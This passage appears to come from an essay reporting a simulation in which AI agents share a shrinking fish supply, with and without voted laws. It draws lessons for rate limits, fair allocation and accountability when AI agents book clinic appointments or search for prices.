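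When there was enough fish for everyone, the group lasted all twelve rounds with no one starving in 21 of 40 runs without laws and 30 of 40 with them. The difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed all five agents, laws hardly helped, and only one of 40 groups avoided starvation. The agents often proposed expelling a member to save the rest, but usually voted against it when they could see who would be expelled.

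Under scarcity, a reserve of 100 units that the agents could vote to share out raised the number of successful groups from one to 11, ten of which kept all five members. Rules are limited in the same way at a clinic with too few appointments. They can stop agents from hoarding slots, but the clinic needs more dentists to shorten the wait.

Equal limits can be unfair to people with greater needs. One appointment a month is enough for most patients, but not for someone having a course of treatment. Limits on each account also work only if the site can recognise users or their agents. And a limit on the number of requests doesn't stop everyone from asking for 9 am. The clinic could deal with this by collecting requests for ten minutes and then allocating the slots by need or by lottery, so that users would gain nothing from an agent that acts faster or asks for more.

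The limit should also come from somebody who is accountable to the people it affects. If providers agreed to limit how hard their agents search for low prices, they could describe the agreement as a way to protect shops' servers, but shoppers would pay more. A site operator could also set a limit well below what its servers can handle to make outside agents less useful than its own. Users are more likely to spot this if the operator publishes its servers' capacity along with the limit, and if its own agent has to obey the same limit.
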